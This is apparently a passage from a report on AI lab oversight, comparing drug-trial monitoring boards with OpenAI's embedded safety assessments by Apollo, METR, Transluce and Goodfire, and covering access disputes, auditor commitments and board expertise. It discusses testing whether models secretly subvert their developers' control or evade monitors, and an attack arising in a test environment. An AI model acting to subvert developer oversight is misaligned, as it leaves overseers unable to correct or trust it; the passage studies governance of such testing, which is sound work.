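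The rules for stopping a trial are normally written before the first results arrive. This partly protects a good drug from bad luck. If a board checked a useless drug's results five times, at evenly spaced points, and applied the usual 5% standard each time, it would have about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding at least once that the drug made a difference. So boards demand stronger evidence at the early checks. Setting the rules in advance also makes it harder for the company to dismiss a result it dislikes.

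In December 2006, one of these boards advised Pfizer to stop a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug on which the company had spent about $800 million. Of the roughly 15,000 patients in the trial, 82 who were taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 who were not. Pfizer's chief executive had praised the drug to investors two days earlier. The company immediately stopped the trial and abandoned the drug.

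| Body | Advises | Chosen by | What it sees | What happens to its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's former ethics board | The company | Axon at first | Products Axon brought to it | Published reports, which Axon could ignore |
| OpenAI's well-being council | The company | OpenAI | Questions about users' well-being | OpenAI decides what to do |
| FDA drug committee | The regulator | The regulator | The company's data and the regulator's analysis | A public vote, which the regulator can overrule |
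| Data monitoring board | The company running the trial | Usually that company | Results that the company can't see | A confidential recommendation, usually under rules set in advance |

The trial boards show that advisers can be powerful even when the company they restrain appoints them and keeps their advice private. Like the FDA's committees, the boards examine the evidence themselves and advise when somebody has to make a decision. Pfizer also knew that regulators and courts could later find out what its advisers had recommended. It could hardly have kept giving people the drug after being told that more of the people taking it were dying.

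A lab could copy part of this by having an outside group keep some tests secret from the staff who train a model, run them before release, and send the results to the board's safety committee and management at the same time. The board would agree beforehand which results should stop the release. The comparison with medicine fails if experts disagree about what a test result means, because they rarely disagree about whether a patient has died.

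### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testing of AI models used to happen mostly near the end of development. OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity, among other things. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies went further and gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored those models. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

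Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The danger also depended on things outside the model, such as whether the lab's monitors were running, which an assessor who receives only the model cannot check.

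After Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
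| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests may have missed | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one used only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software |

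If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 4,000 hours on the assessment, roughly three times what the five members of OpenAI's safety committee would give the foundation in a year at five hours a week each. The assessment also starts from claims that directors might hear from management. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of these claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. A director could ask for a verdict on each claim.

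The terms vary by assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of one agreement. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI provides computing and office space. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

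The unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, or take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. The findings give directors evidence that management did not write, some of it about internal models, where the Hugging Face attack began. But because the public won't see those findings, the committee may be the only body outside management that can insist on a response.

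Apollo has similar rights to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers might not know what information was left out.

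OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which typically make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. Goodfire's case shows why such rules are needed. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is a good sign of independence. But the main audience for Goodfire's assessment is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The assessment may make the models safer without giving the directors much information.

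In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but directors should still be told of the finding, because they may have to decide on a release before the repair is finished.

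### How much access is enough?

Critics soon complained that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

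OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Transluce has said that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI has good reasons to limit access, since an outsider who could read every message might leak its algorithms or employees' private information. But the restriction on conversations is harder to defend if it discourages people from reporting problems. One of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October says he lost his job over how he had communicated with METR. Their former colleagues may be reluctant to approach an assessor when they know management will hear about it.

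The disagreement grew in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the access OpenAI had initially intended to give, and that talks were continuing. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test. Apollo had already said that the pilot's original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

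If Meinke is right, Nightingale's conclusion seems right too. Records from one part of one model's training might show whether that part rewarded subversion, but they can't show that no model attempted subversion while staff were using it. Apollo's right to describe its limits has at least made the problem known. Transluce could take a dispute like this to the Safety and Security Committee. If Apollo can as well, the committee could easily help by telling management either to provide the missing access or to stop presenting the assessment as a test of all four claims.

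Assessors can be useful even without the board if their findings create public pressure. NPR reported that METR's recent assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development had led to calls for new regulation. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The published terms of OpenAI's pilot don't require a release to wait for an assessor's findings.

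### Who will hire the auditors?

The White House has also asked AI companies to hire outside auditors. On December 3, 2026, it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so, and to form internal safety teams, by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement the companies signed in September. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so the company may count its assessors towards the auditor requirement.

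An auditor would normally do different work from an assessor. Apollo is trying to find out how models behave, while an auditor would check whether the company follows its own procedures, for instance whether its monitors were on during a test. Both checks would have been useful before the Hugging Face attack. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies could choose their auditors before anyone has decided what they should check.

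As of early December, it was unclear whether the auditors would report to boards or to management. American accounting law is a good model. Since 2002, it has required a listed company's audit committee, rather than its finance chief, to appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor and to settle disagreements between the auditor and management. An AI lab could give its board's safety committee the same responsibilities without waiting for a law.

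OpenAI's pilot only partly follows this model. The committee will receive Transluce's full findings, but the company signed the agreements, approves the staff and controls access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is stronger in one respect, because it must approve the reviewers when it asks for an outside review of a Risk Report. An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to please whoever awards it, so a board that wants frank answers should award the contract itself.

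### Advice as cover

Advisers can also make a company look careful without changing what it does. Schuett and colleagues discuss "ethics washing", in which companies use ethical principles mainly for publicity, and point out that famous advisers can add glamour. Delaware law generally protects directors who rely on a committee, or on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, so directors who want to approve a release have some reason to look for an expert who will reassure them.

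How much reassurance is worth depends on how often the adviser would have objected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A friendly adviser clears 95% of safe models but also 80% of dangerous ones. After this adviser clears the model, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086

or about 8.6%, so the directors have learned almost nothing. If a stricter adviser clears 80% of safe models and only 10% of dangerous ones, the chance falls to about 1.4%. When either adviser objects, however, the chance rises to between 31% and 33%. A board should pay close attention when a friendly adviser says no, but it shouldn't take much comfort when the same adviser says yes.

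The risk of providing cover is a good argument against secret advice from people management chose, but a weaker one against advisers who can publish the limits of their work, because they can withdraw their support in public. Axon, for example, gained credibility from its ethics board for three years, then lost much of it in a few days. A board can also protect itself by asking each assessor what they could not test and by recording management's written answer to every serious finding. Without that record, directors who ignored experts could later still say truthfully that they had consulted them.

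### Can advice replace expert directors?

There is a good case for relying on advisers, because they can supply expertise that a board lacks. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's company board has a specialist in biological weapons. A leading specialist might refuse the legal duties of a director but be willing to spend a week examining a new model. Advisers also keep working in their fields, so their knowledge stays current. Someone who still works in a laboratory is probably better able to judge whether a missing laboratory step would stop an attacker.

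But somebody has to realise that the question needs asking, and directors without expertise may not, as Lowry and colleagues' interviews about cybersecurity suggested. Such directors might hire excellent advisers and ask them to review the wrong thing. Before the Hugging Face attack, for instance, directors could have commissioned a good study of how safely OpenAI's models answered users, when the real danger was in a test environment.

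Directors also have to judge the advice they receive. In the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI, a director without technical knowledge would hear one research leader complain about access to a single part of training and another call this a mischaracterisation. Both would sound confident, so the director would have to understand what training records can prove about a model's behaviour in use to decide who was right. Paul Christiano or Zico Kolter could probably work that out quickly and explain to the rest of the safety committee why the missing access mattered.

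Anthropic would find this harder, because none of its outside directors has a research background in AI. The directors could ask a second adviser to explain the first one's report, which would be better than asking management. But that adviser could not call for a vote, refuse to approve a release, or persuade directors in a private session. Axon's advisers had given their opinion on armed drones before the company announced them, and their only remaining way to object was to resign.
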